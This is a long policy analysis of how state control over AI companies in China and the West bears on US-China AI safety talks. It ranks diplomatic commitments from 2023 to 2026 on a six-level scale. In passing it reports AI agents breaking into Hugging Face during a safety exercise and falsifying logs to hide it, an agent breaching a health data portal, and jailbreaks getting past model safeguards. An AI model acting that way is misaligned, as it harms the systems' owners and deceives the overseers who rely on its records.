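# State control of Chinese AI companies, Western governments' leverage over theirs, and the prospects of international AI safety talks

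## The question and the argument behind it

International AI safety talks are discussions between governments about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, such as its use in cyberattacks or in making biological weapons, and accidents with systems that act on their own. The United States and China matter most to these talks because companies in those two countries build most of the leading systems. In September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start a dialogue on the subject and to set up a direct channel for AI incidents, as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

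Governments make the promises in international AI safety talks, but private companies build the systems those promises cover. The Chinese state has strong control over its companies, which might enable China to keep the commitments it signs, or might give other countries little reason to believe them. It is also an open question whether Western governments have enough control over OpenAI, Google or Anthropic to keep their own commitments.

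### Who builds the models

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and private companies build nearly all of them. Stanford HAI's annual survey, the *AI Index Report 2026*, uses a hand-picked list of "notable" models, a wider class than frontier models. For 2025, the list has 87 models from industry alone and one from academia. Fifty of the year's models came from the United States and thirty from China. OpenAI released 19, Google 12 and the Chinese technology company Alibaba 11.

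China's AI developers are either technology giants (Alibaba, Tencent, and TikTok's owner ByteDance) or start-ups such as DeepSeek and Zhipu, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. They have much less to spend than their American rivals. The six leading Chinese companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, and the United States has roughly 16 times China's computing power for AI.

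Estimates of the gap between the best American and Chinese models vary with the measure and the month. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) put the top American model only 2.7% ahead in March 2026. 80,000 Hours puts Chinese models about six and a half months behind. More recently, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* gave the leading American model 65 points and the leading Chinese one 47 on an index that combines many benchmarks. It suggested that the lag could reach nine months, though a recent change in the index's method had set the Chinese models back somewhat. By all these estimates, China is behind but close. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks this complicates cooperation because China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

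The two industries also release their models differently. A trained model is in effect a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. Most leading American companies keep that file to themselves and sell access to the model over the internet. Most of the Chinese companies publish it for anyone to download, run and modify, a practice known as open weights. Some licences forbid commercial use, but nobody can recall the copies that have already been downloaded.

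This difference matters a great deal for a safety agreement. A government with the legal power could order a company to switch off a closed model. But once a company has published a model's weights, its government cannot stop the copies running abroad, so control over an open-weights developer is useful mainly before release. The same is true of American open models, and Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) reported that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, wants more of them.

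Safeguards are the filters and training that make a model refuse or block dangerous requests. They can fail even when the developer keeps the model's weights private. In 2026 the US government temporarily restricted access to Fable 5, a public Anthropic model, because it believed it knew of a way round the model's safeguards (a "jailbreak"). Anthropic maintained that the problem was limited. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats the episode as a dispute over who decides when a model is safe to release. A developer that keeps the weights private can at least fix such a fault for every user at once, but anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can leave out the filters and retrain the model until it stops refusing.

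### Why governments negotiate

One motive for talks is the risk of accidents. In July 2026 nearly 700 AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise, and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. VOA reports this incident and another in which, according to Australia, an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. Because such agents can act across borders, a government whose hospitals go offline has to guess whether the cause is a foreign accident or a foreign attack, and a wrong guess could be worse than the original fault. Bessent gave much the same reason for the US-China talks in November 2026. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him on preventing "a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also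 expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release.

Rivalry is another motive. A company that delays a product for safety's sake may lose customers to less cautious competitors, and a country that restrains its industry may likewise fall behind others. The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development* describes this as a collective action problem among both companies and states. The textbook remedy is mutual limits, but the commentary predicts no limits on development and calls an agreement to warn each other of incidents the most feasible one for the two governments. It argues that both would like to have AI that is good at hacking, but neither wants criminals to have it or an autonomous system to start a crisis by mistake.

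Not everyone accepts that the United States needs an agreement to slow down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American companies closely, for example by training on the outputs of American models or copying methods that those companies have already proven. If American developers slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to draw on, so Washington could perhaps regulate alone without giving up its lead. This argument is only about pace, though, and does not affect the case for a warning channel, which the United States cannot set up alone.

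Governments in AI safety talks depend on companies that are not part of them. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls frontier AI the first technology of such importance to be driven by private firms without a government developing or incubating it, and notes that the expertise sits in small teams inside the leading developers. Even a hotline between governments would depend on these companies. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system requiring its major AI companies to report serious incidents. Without one, officials may have no information to share over the hotline.

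At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Britain and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which are promises made by AI developers. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, describes them as an attempt to build a global consensus by engaging directly with developers. Few Chinese companies joined at first, which the Carnegie Endowment considered a substantial limitation. That December, a Chinese think tank announced separate commitments for Chinese companies. Unless a government backs these promises, a company can drop them whenever it wants.

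### Five premises

The argument that state control decides who can be a real party to an agreement has five premises. State control here means a government's power to direct, permit, stop or inspect what a company does, whether or not it owns the company.

1. An agreement is worth little unless each government can make its developers keep it.
2. Beijing can make Chinese developers keep it.
3. Western governments can make theirs keep it only weakly.
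4. A government joins an agreement only if it expects to gain.
5. A promise counts only if others can check it.

How much control premise 1 requires depends on the agreement. Exchanging notes on test methods requires almost none. An incident channel requires a duty to report, and a cap on training requires the power to stop a company in the middle of its most valuable project. Control may not be enough, though, if a government does not know how to use it. Asia Society finds an "expertise-authority gap" in both capitals, where the bodies that know how to evaluate a frontier model mostly cannot give orders, and vice versa.

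*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, states premise 2 without much hedging. It says Chinese regulators have both the legal authority and the operational capacity to enforce frontier safety rules, since they already make AI companies follow far more onerous rules on content. The Cairo Review agrees that Beijing has far more coercive leverage over private firms than Washington has. But it says the common American picture, in which Beijing could nationalise its AI companies overnight, is partly true and mostly misleading, because a takeover could drive away the researchers who make those companies worth controlling. Having this power also doesn't mean Beijing has used it. In *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, in The Indian Express, the analyst Poe Zhao explains that China's binding rules apply to companies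 that offer AI services to the public. The official framework that covers models deceiving their testers or escaping test environments is only guidance.

The evidence for premise 3 starts with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of six American technology companies signed in September 2026. A former negotiator for the US committee that screens foreign investment found nothing in the accord that legally compels the signers to change their behaviour (*Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, Homeland Security News Wire). The companies "believe" that each of them "should" adopt certain controls, and no government lawyer would accept either word in an enforceable contract. An executive order of June 2026 likewise asks developers for up to 30 days' access to certain models before release, and they may decline. But the government did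 use export-control law to restrict Fable 5, according to Asia Society. "Western governments" also covers more than the White House, and *Emergency Response Measures* counts California, New York and the European Union among the places that already favour mandatory safety policies and testing. The premise's "weakly" may therefore be right on average but wrong in a particular case.

Premise 4, which readers usually apply to China, is just as awkward for the United States. Trump told other leaders at a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that his country opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Even Americans who favour a slower pace tend to want a larger lead over China first. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large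 the lead would have to be, and nobody had a clear answer. If no lead is ever large enough, the United States will never expect to gain from accepting a limit.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, draws the bleakest conclusion from premise 5. In an interview quoted by the Associated Press, he contrasted AI with the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War and said of China that "we don't have trust and we can't verify". Chinese officials have the same problem, because they cannot look inside OpenAI's data centres, and they also worry that the White House may not know what is going on there.

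### Two conclusions from the same fact

Together, premises 1 to 3 imply that China is better able to carry out an agreement. If Xi accepts a limit, the state can impose it on Alibaba or DeepSeek through regulators, party channels, procurement or the allocation of computing power. An American president who accepts the same limit has to get a law through Congress, find an existing statute broad enough to cover it, or persuade the companies to comply. On this view, the main weakness in any agreement is in Washington and allied capitals, and the remedy is stronger domestic law there.

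Premises 4 and 5 lead to a different conclusion, again because of state control. Lawfare observes that once Beijing has identified a technology as strategically important, it pushes local governments, companies, banks and research institutions in the same direction. A limit on AI would then hold back the state's own programme as well as some private firms, so the state may not want one. Other countries may also find it hard to believe that China is complying, because a government that can order its companies to comply can also order them to stop, and perhaps to keep quiet about it. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, an essay on how AI treaties might fail, imagines a slower failure in which China signs and its regulators follow the treaty at first, but developers and local officials press them until the requirements gradually weaken. The essay argues that regulators in a democracy can enforce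 a rule even when business or the government does not want them to. That seems a real advantage, but only where there is a rule to enforce, and the White House Accord does not provide one.

These conclusions can both be true. China may be able to keep a promise that it does not want to make, or one that outsiders cannot confirm it is keeping. But the conclusions identify different obstacles, so they imply different priorities for negotiators. If the obstacle is doubt that promises are being kept, new American statutes will not remove it, and negotiators should work on inspection and other forms of verification, meaning checks by another party on whether they are.

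### Attending, committing and complying

People who ask whether China will "take part" in AI safety talks may be asking whether it will attend, commit or comply. Attending means sending officials to a meeting. This demands little of a government but can be useful. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the realistic short-term goal was a conversation about how each country sees the risks. Committing means accepting a stated obligation. Complying means that companies and ministries then do what the obligation requires, even when it harms their interests.

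An understanding from November 2026 shows how much attendance, commitment and compliance can differ. Trump and Xi both attended a meeting in Shenzhen. Bessent then said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is a loose commitment, and there is no basis yet for judging compliance because neither government has explained how the understanding will work, as Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Even a full record of attendance would not show whether China or the United States had complied.

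The next sections cover, in order, China's record of attending talks and making commitments, how far Beijing controls its companies (premise 2), its reasons for joining or refusing (premise 4), and ways to check its promises (premise 5). The sections on American and European leverage, government access to private models, and the powers Western governments could still acquire all test premise 3. Premise 1 has no section of its own because the control an agreement needs depends on what the parties have promised.

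## What taking part in AI safety talks means, and what China has done so far

Attending, committing and complying are too coarse for sorting real events, because a "commitment" can be a paragraph of good intentions or a treaty with inspectors. A finer scale has six levels of participation, ranked by what a government owes other governments afterwards:

1. Attending: the government sends officials to a meeting and owes nothing afterwards.
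2. Signing a declaration: it endorses a text about risks or principles, but the text sets no duty precise enough for anyone to catch it in a breach.
3. Regular government dialogue: it undertakes to keep meeting, so its duty is to turn up again.
4. Warning of incidents: it undertakes to tell other governments when an AI system causes, or nearly causes, serious harm.
5. Commitments that bind companies: it promises other governments that its developers will do something, such as test a model before release, and it has to make them do it.
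6. Limits that others verify: it accepts a cap or a ban and lets outsiders check.

A higher level demands more of a government, but it doesn't always do more good. For example, a timely warning could be worth more than an unenforced treaty. Only promises to other governments count here, because a country can repeal its own AI rules without breaking a promise to another country.

### Declarations and one meeting, 2023 to 2025

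In November 2023 Wu Zhaohui, a Chinese vice-minister of science and technology, attended the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, and China signed the Bletchley Declaration along with the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union. The signatories acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and resolved to cooperate and to meet again. Signing the declaration was level 2 participation, and it did not require anyone to test, report or stop anything. On the summit's second day a smaller group of governments, which did not include China, agreed with several leading companies that governments should help to test models before release. China sent officials to the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, but did not sign the ministers' statement, so its participation there was level 1.

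A week before the Seoul summit, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their governments' first official talks devoted to AI. China's Foreign Ministry led a delegation that included the science and industry ministries and the internet regulator. The two sides issued no joint statement and didn't hold another round before the Biden administration left office. The Geneva talks also belong at level 1 because they didn't become a regular dialogue.

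The most specific promise of those years came in Lima in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting, but it was still a declaration, with no way to check that either side was keeping it. It also concerned only the armed forces, which each president already commanded in his own country, so neither needed leverage over an AI company to keep it.

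China signed the statement on inclusive and sustainable AI at the Paris summit in February 2025, along with France, India and dozens of other countries. The United States and Britain refused, for different reasons. Vice-President JD Vance warned in his speech against excessive regulation, while the British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. A government may therefore refuse to sign because it finds a text too weak or too strong, so counting signatures is a poor way to measure how seriously a government takes safety.

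China then began to write texts of its own. In Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based in that city, and China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan. The plan says much about development and open technology, and it also recommends testing for risks and sharing information about threats. These proposals show that Beijing wants to host the organization and shape the rules. But China published the plan alone and it binds no government, including China's, so it doesn't count on the scale until others join and accept duties under it.

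The United Nations is the other forum that Beijing favours. In August 2025 the General Assembly decided to create a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and scheduled the dialogue's first full session for Geneva in July 2026. The dialogue is formally level 3 because it recurs, but it commits states to little, since the panel's reports are meant to inform policy without prescribing any, and the mandate excludes military uses. Vice-President Han Zheng repeated China's usual message at the UN in September 2026, calling for "a people-centered approach", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Washington is much less enthusiastic. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that month that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence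 dialogue and incident channel*. China has been more willing than the United States to take part in large multilateral forums, but it could comply with the texts it volunteered for with almost no sacrifice.

### From Beijing in May to Washington in September

Trump's state visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026 was the first by an American president in nine years. The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), lists an agreement to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", a return visit by Xi in the autumn, and support for each other as hosts of the year's G20 and APEC summits (APEC is a forum of Pacific Rim economies). Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, credited the meeting with helping to move AI into "a more pragmatic framework for bilateral strategic dialogue". This amounts to a place on the agenda, so the summit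 counts as level 1 for AI safety.

The May summit did give officials a timetable, though. CSIS, a Washington think tank, expected it to be the first of four that year (*Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China*, 2026), and officials would want to have something to announce at each of the next three.

The AI talks began on Sunday 20 September in New York, three days before Xi's state visit. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese team and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American one, which included US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer. The meeting was mostly about trade. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) has only one sentence on AI below the headline. China's Commerce Ministry later described the meeting as the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US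 hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), though the two countries had held AI talks in Geneva two years earlier. In New York, the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, as Stan reported.

Xi was in the United States from 23 to 25 September, and on the 26th each government had its own list of results online. The American one is The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which Tulsa Today reprinted in *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese one is China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), where AI is item seven, between drug enforcement and the loan of two giant pandas. The passages on AI are almost the same, but not quite:

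| Point | White House text | Chinese text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
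| Warnings | A bilateral communication channel for "SI incidents" | A bilateral communication channel for "AI incidents" |
| Terminology | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" rather than "artificial intelligence" | No such agreement; "AI" throughout |

Most of these differences are trivial. The last is minor in substance but awkward, because the White House announced an agreement between the two leaders that the Chinese list omits. An outcome that only one government reports is weaker evidence than one that both report, and this matters more for the November military understanding.

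The two governments do agree on the dialogue and the channel. They have committed to another meeting, at which they will exchange views, and to a communication channel, for which neither text sets a date. Neither text defines an incident or obliges a government to use the channel once it exists. Berkowitz pointed out at the time that nobody knew which incidents would be serious enough or what kind of notice each side would give. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that by mid-November public statements still did not cover who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The two countries have therefore agreed to build the channel that level 4 needs, but they have not yet promised to give warnings. If a Chinese or American AI agent disabled a hospital network abroad and its government kept quiet, that government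 would not have broken any commitment in either text.

According to the Chinese list, the two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". The item does not mention AI, but such a memorandum would be a natural place for a rule on military AI if both sides wanted one.

### The November round

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he hoped the two sides would exchange testing methods. He also wanted them to share practices "for keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to The Straits Times. This goes further than the two September lists, which don't mention testing, but Bessent was describing an American expectation. Developers would also still be free to ignore the methods being compared, so the exchange would remain at level 3, though it would be a more useful kind. *US Treasury Secretary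 Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) noted that the speech contained no commitment to slow AI development.

Two weeks later, the Chinese business publication Caixin ran an opinion piece with a more demanding proposal. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) (roughly, "What should the US-China AI dialogue discuss next?"), Gilad Abiri argued that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. An agreement on that would be level 5, because each government would answer to the other for its companies' conduct. Publication in Caixin does not make the proposal Beijing's position.

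Both governments had confirmed 27 November as the date of the next round, according to a Taiwanese report, UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Their teams had been settling the agenda, topics and participants, partly online and partly in person. On 24 November Caixin still described the meeting as due that month. It is unclear whether the officials met. If they did, the dialogue has had a second round and can fairly be called regular. If they didn't meet in November, they missed the date in both September lists, and the dialogue would for now look more like the 2024 Geneva talks.

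### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi had met in the meantime, on 19 November in Shenzhen, alongside the APEC summit. According to the Chinese account, both sides pledged greater cooperation on AI and drug controls and promised an action plan for stable relations. The US had not yet published its own account when Bloomberg filed its report, which The Straits Times ran as *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University called the meeting the friendliest of the year's but expected no substantive change from summit diplomacy.

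The understanding on military AI became public the next day, when Bessent described it on CNBC. VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included it. The wording therefore depends on that one interview, in which his phrasing varied. AsiaOne quotes him as saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He also said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human.

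"Any" and "major" lead to very different rules. A ship's defences may fire at an incoming missile automatically because a person would be too slow. A rule about any military decision would seem to forbid this, while a rule about major operations would not cover it. Udinmwen notes that the governments have still to decide which operations are major. It is just as uncertain what counts as involvement. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm each strike.

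The same Czech report compares Bessent's version with the Chinese one. According to China's Foreign Ministry, the two countries should prevent AI safety risks and ensure that the technology stays under human control. The ministry did not mention limits on military systems. Xi had already used similar language at the White House on 24 September, when he said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control (Financial Express' *US-China talks*). The two accounts don't contradict each other, because a general principle of human control would cover armed forces too. Xi may have agreed to exactly what Bessent described and Beijing preferred not to publish it, or Xi may have repeated his usual line and Bessent took it as a military commitment.

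American and Chinese officers met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, and the Chinese summary of their talks covers safety at sea and in the air but doesn't mention AI (Global Times, *China, US militaries hold working group meeting*, 2026). This is only weak evidence against the understanding, because those talks have a fixed maritime agenda and the officers could hardly have taken up something their presidents had discussed a day earlier.

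Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, explained to VOA why the missing detail matters. China's military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. Without clear limits on which decisions stay with humans, he argued, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends, leaving a person only to press the button. The American armed forces face the same temptation, and nothing Bessent described would rule out such reliance by either side.

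The Shenzhen understanding is hard to place on the scale because it concerns a limit, the subject of level 6, but has no agreed text and no way to check compliance. It is less formal than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons but which both governments published. It therefore belongs somewhat below level 2 until Beijing confirms it or the two sides write it down.

The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi plan to hold their fourth meeting of the year. AsiaOne expects them to deal with the tariff cuts and the fate of the trade truce there. A wider G20 agreement on AI seems unlikely while the United States is host because, according to Stan, Washington has asked the group not to govern AI. Any progress on AI in Miami would more probably come from the two presidents' meeting.

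### Who speaks for China

China has been represented by a range of officials so far. A science vice-minister went to Bletchley, the Foreign Ministry led in Geneva, the premier spoke in Shanghai and the vice-president spoke at the UN. He Lifeng, the vice-premier who runs the trade talks, has led on AI with Washington since September 2026. Los Angeles Times' *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*, a supplement from Chinese state media, reports how Foreign Minister Wang Yi described the general division of labour after the Washington summit. Diplomats coordinate, the militaries keep up their own dialogue, and the departments for trade, finance and law enforcement strengthen their contacts. His description included no separate channel for AI, and UDN reported that preparations for the November round went ahead under the trade mechanism.

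A vice-premier outranks the ministries that regulate AI companies, so an agreement he accepts is more likely to reach them as an instruction. But trade negotiators do not evaluate models, and AI now shares an agenda with tariffs. The trade truce comes up for extension on 10 January 2027, and a quarrel over it could cause an AI meeting to be cancelled. The Americans have made the same choice with Bessent, whose Treasury neither tests models nor regulates their developers.

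Some of China's experts belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association, which launched around the Paris summit in February 2025. It presents itself abroad as China's counterpart to bodies such as the UK AISI, the British institute that tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. The association, a network of universities and research institutes, can compare test methods with foreign institutes but cannot order Alibaba or DeepSeek to run a test. The UK AISI cannot give such orders either, so two bodies of this kind could have a productive exchange without changing what any company does.

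Chinese and Western scientists also meet outside government channels. At the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series that began in 2023, they have signed statements that go well beyond what their governments accept. At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, the signers proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. They included Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, who have both won the Turing Award in computing.

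Such researchers do not all want what Western advocates of caution want. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, a Turkish report, describes a forum in Hong Kong in early December 2026, days after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had published new calls for caution. The Chinese experts there opposed a general slowdown but favoured working with the United States on safety. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory and sits on a national AI advisory committee, put development first and would restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University said AI had already begun to contribute to its own improvement, but did not conclude that development should slow down. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wanted to treat AI like civil aviation, with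 safety standards and mandatory incident reporting.

Gong's proposal would give China the domestic reporting duty that an incident channel needs, but he was only speaking at a conference. Advisers like Gao and Gong can show a foreign government which ideas are respectable in Beijing, and some of those ideas may later become policy. But neither advisers nor companies can make promises on the government's behalf. The companies have mostly taken part by signing voluntary pledges, as Zhipu did with the Seoul commitments in 2024. An American negotiator who wants a promise from China needs it from He Lifeng or Xi.

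### How far each country has gone

China has clearly reached level 2, since it signed at Bletchley and in Paris and published the Lima statement. It has also accepted level 3 in writing. One round was held in September, and it is unclear whether a second followed. At level 4, it has agreed to build a channel but has not promised to use it. China has made no promise to another government at level 5 or 6 in any of these talks.

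The United States has not reached a higher level than China in their dealings with each other, because the September agreements bind both equally or not at all. In Paris it stayed a level below China. It has done more with its allies. It joined the testing arrangement on the second day at Bletchley, and in 2024 it helped set up a network of government AI safety institutes that did not include China. These are working relationships between officials, at level 3, and they impose no duties on developers. The nearest the United States has come to level 5 is the Council of Europe's treaty on AI and human rights, which the Biden administration signed in September 2024. Signing a treaty without ratifying it does not bind a country to carry it out, and this one leaves governments considerable freedom in applying it to private companies. The White House Accord of September 2026 concerns frontier developers,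 but the companies made those promises to Trump, and no foreign government can hold Washington to them.

The talks have not yet tested whether Beijing's control over its companies makes it a better partner than Washington, because neither government has promised the other anything that would require forcing a developer to act against its own interests. A working channel for reporting incidents would probably be the first commitment to require this, since a company that has just lost control of a model has strong reasons to keep quiet about it.

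## How the Chinese state controls its AI companies, and where that control stops

A government can own a company, direct its work, decide which of its products may reach the public, or obtain its information. These are separate powers. Beijing owns little of most leading AI developers, yet it can keep any of their chatbots off the Chinese market. An official who can block a chatbot may not know what its developer plans to train next. Whether Beijing can make Chinese developers keep an agreement, as Premise 2 assumes, depends on which of these powers the agreement requires.

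### Shares and Party committees

Most of China's leading AI developers are private companies. In 2025 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, controlled it through a partnership that held 99% of its shares. Zhipu has taken money from several city governments' investment funds, but it also listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, as did its rival MiniMax.

The state holds some small stakes with special rights, often called golden shares. In 2021 a company backed by the internet regulator's investment fund bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, which let it name one of the three directors. State funds later took similar stakes in subsidiaries of Alibaba and Tencent. That one director cannot outvote the other two, but can read the board's papers and warn them what regulators will not accept. These subsidiaries mostly run news, video and social media services, so the regulator probably wanted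 a say over content. A seat on a subsidiary's board carries no vote on what the parent company's AI laboratory trains.

Party committees are more common than golden shares. The Communist Party's constitution calls for a Party organisation wherever three or more members work, and the Company Law requires companies to provide the conditions for that organisation's activities. The committee's powers depend on who owns the company. In a state-owned enterprise it discusses and decides major matters, while in a private company its formal job is to guide and supervise compliance with the law and to carry out Party policy among the staff. A manager at Alibaba would be unwise to ignore the Party secretary, but the secretary has no clear legal power to cancel a project.

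In 2018, regulators ordered ByteDance to close a popular joke-sharing app for vulgar content. The founder, Zhang Yiming, apologised in public and promised to strengthen the Party's work inside the company and raise the number of content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000. The case suggests that regulators are the first place to look for the power to stop an AI company, since they gave the order, while strengthening the Party organisation was part of how the company made amends.

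### Permission to serve the public

The main rules for chatbots are the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued with six other agencies in 2023. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. Inspectors may ask a provider to explain the source, scale and type of its training data and how its algorithm works. If a provider refuses to correct a violation, inspectors can suspend the service.

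Companies take this seriously. Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only at the end of August, after it had official approval. The CAC has also shown that it will hurt a large company to demonstrate its authority. In July 2021, days after the ride-hailing firm Didi listed in New York, the regulator ordered app stores to remove its app, which did not return until January 2023. Few Western regulators could keep a market leader's app out of app stores for eighteen months with so little notice.

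The assessment is mostly about content, though. A technical document that regulators have used since 2024 lists 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination and breaches of other people's rights, but not a model escaping its operator's control. A developer must prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a separate set that it ought to refuse. *Huawei Unveils 'Safe' DeepSeek Model to Meet China's AI Content Rules* (Jackson, 2025) reports that the CAC has questioned models about Xi Jinping and other sensitive subjects to check that they "embody core socialist values". Huawei and Zhejiang University built a version of a DeepSeek model that counts as safe by these standards. It blocked nearly all of 14 common kinds of harmful request, but only a little over 40% of jailbreaks.

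A regulator could use the same procedure to ask about biological weapons. But Article 2 of the Measures exempts companies and research institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A developer can therefore train a model and test it internally without a permit under these rules, however dangerous the model is. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during a test, and a similar break-in by a Chinese developer's agents could happen during testing that the exemption covers.

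Publishing model weights abroad has also largely fallen outside these rules. Actualno, a Bulgarian news site, notes that companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba treated the open models they posted on international platforms as research tools. Until 2026, the Chinese government supervised chatbots' answers in China much more closely than the export of the underlying models.

### Information, people and money

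Chinese law gives the state very broad rights to information. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work, and article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask for the help they need. The Data Security Law requires companies to cooperate when police or state security officers seek data for national security or a criminal investigation. When the US Department of Homeland Security told civilian agencies in October 2026 to remove DeepSeek's products, it claimed that Chinese law gives the government "extensive authority" over access to private companies' infrastructure, according to Daily Sabah's *US bans govt agencies from using DeepSeek, China vows to protect firms*. The Chinese government objected that the US was stretching the idea of national security. The text of these statutes supports the department's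 claim, although the department is not a neutral interpreter of Chinese law.

A right to demand information is of limited use to officials who do not know what to ask for. Security officers could probably obtain the logs of a failed test at Moonshot AI, another leading developer, if they knew about the test, but these statutes do not require the company to report it.

The state can also restrict travel by the people who hold the information. The exit and entry law allows authorities to stop citizens from leaving China if their departure could endanger national security or interests. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that officials had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Such advice may keep secrets in China, but it also makes it harder for Chinese engineers to discuss safety with foreign colleagues.

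The Manus case shows how far Beijing will go to control who owns AI companies. Manus, a Chinese start-up that made AI agents, had moved to Singapore, and Meta signed a deal to buy it in December 2025. The Commerce Ministry reviewed the deal, and then the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, led a security review, as ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) recounts. In April 2026 the NDRC ordered Meta to unwind the US$2 billion purchase, even though neither the buyer nor, on paper, the seller was Chinese by then. In June the authorities issued wider rules on overseas deals that involve Chinese investors, technology or data.

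Funding gives the state a milder form of influence. Government funds invest in AI companies, and some cities subsidise their computing power. Developers that depend on this support have a reason to listen to officials, but the support is meant to speed up development, and the richest companies need it least. The state can still influence what those companies buy. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. If the report is right, the regulator was able to interfere with their supply of computing power just by giving an instruction.

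### New controls on exports in 2026

In the summer of 2026 the Commerce Ministry held meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai (Zhipu's international name) and other companies about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced closed and open models, including unreleased ones. Reuters reported the meetings, citing three people familiar with the talks, in *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, published by The Straits Times. Officials also discussed making the leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under national security law, and restricting who may fund AI start-ups.

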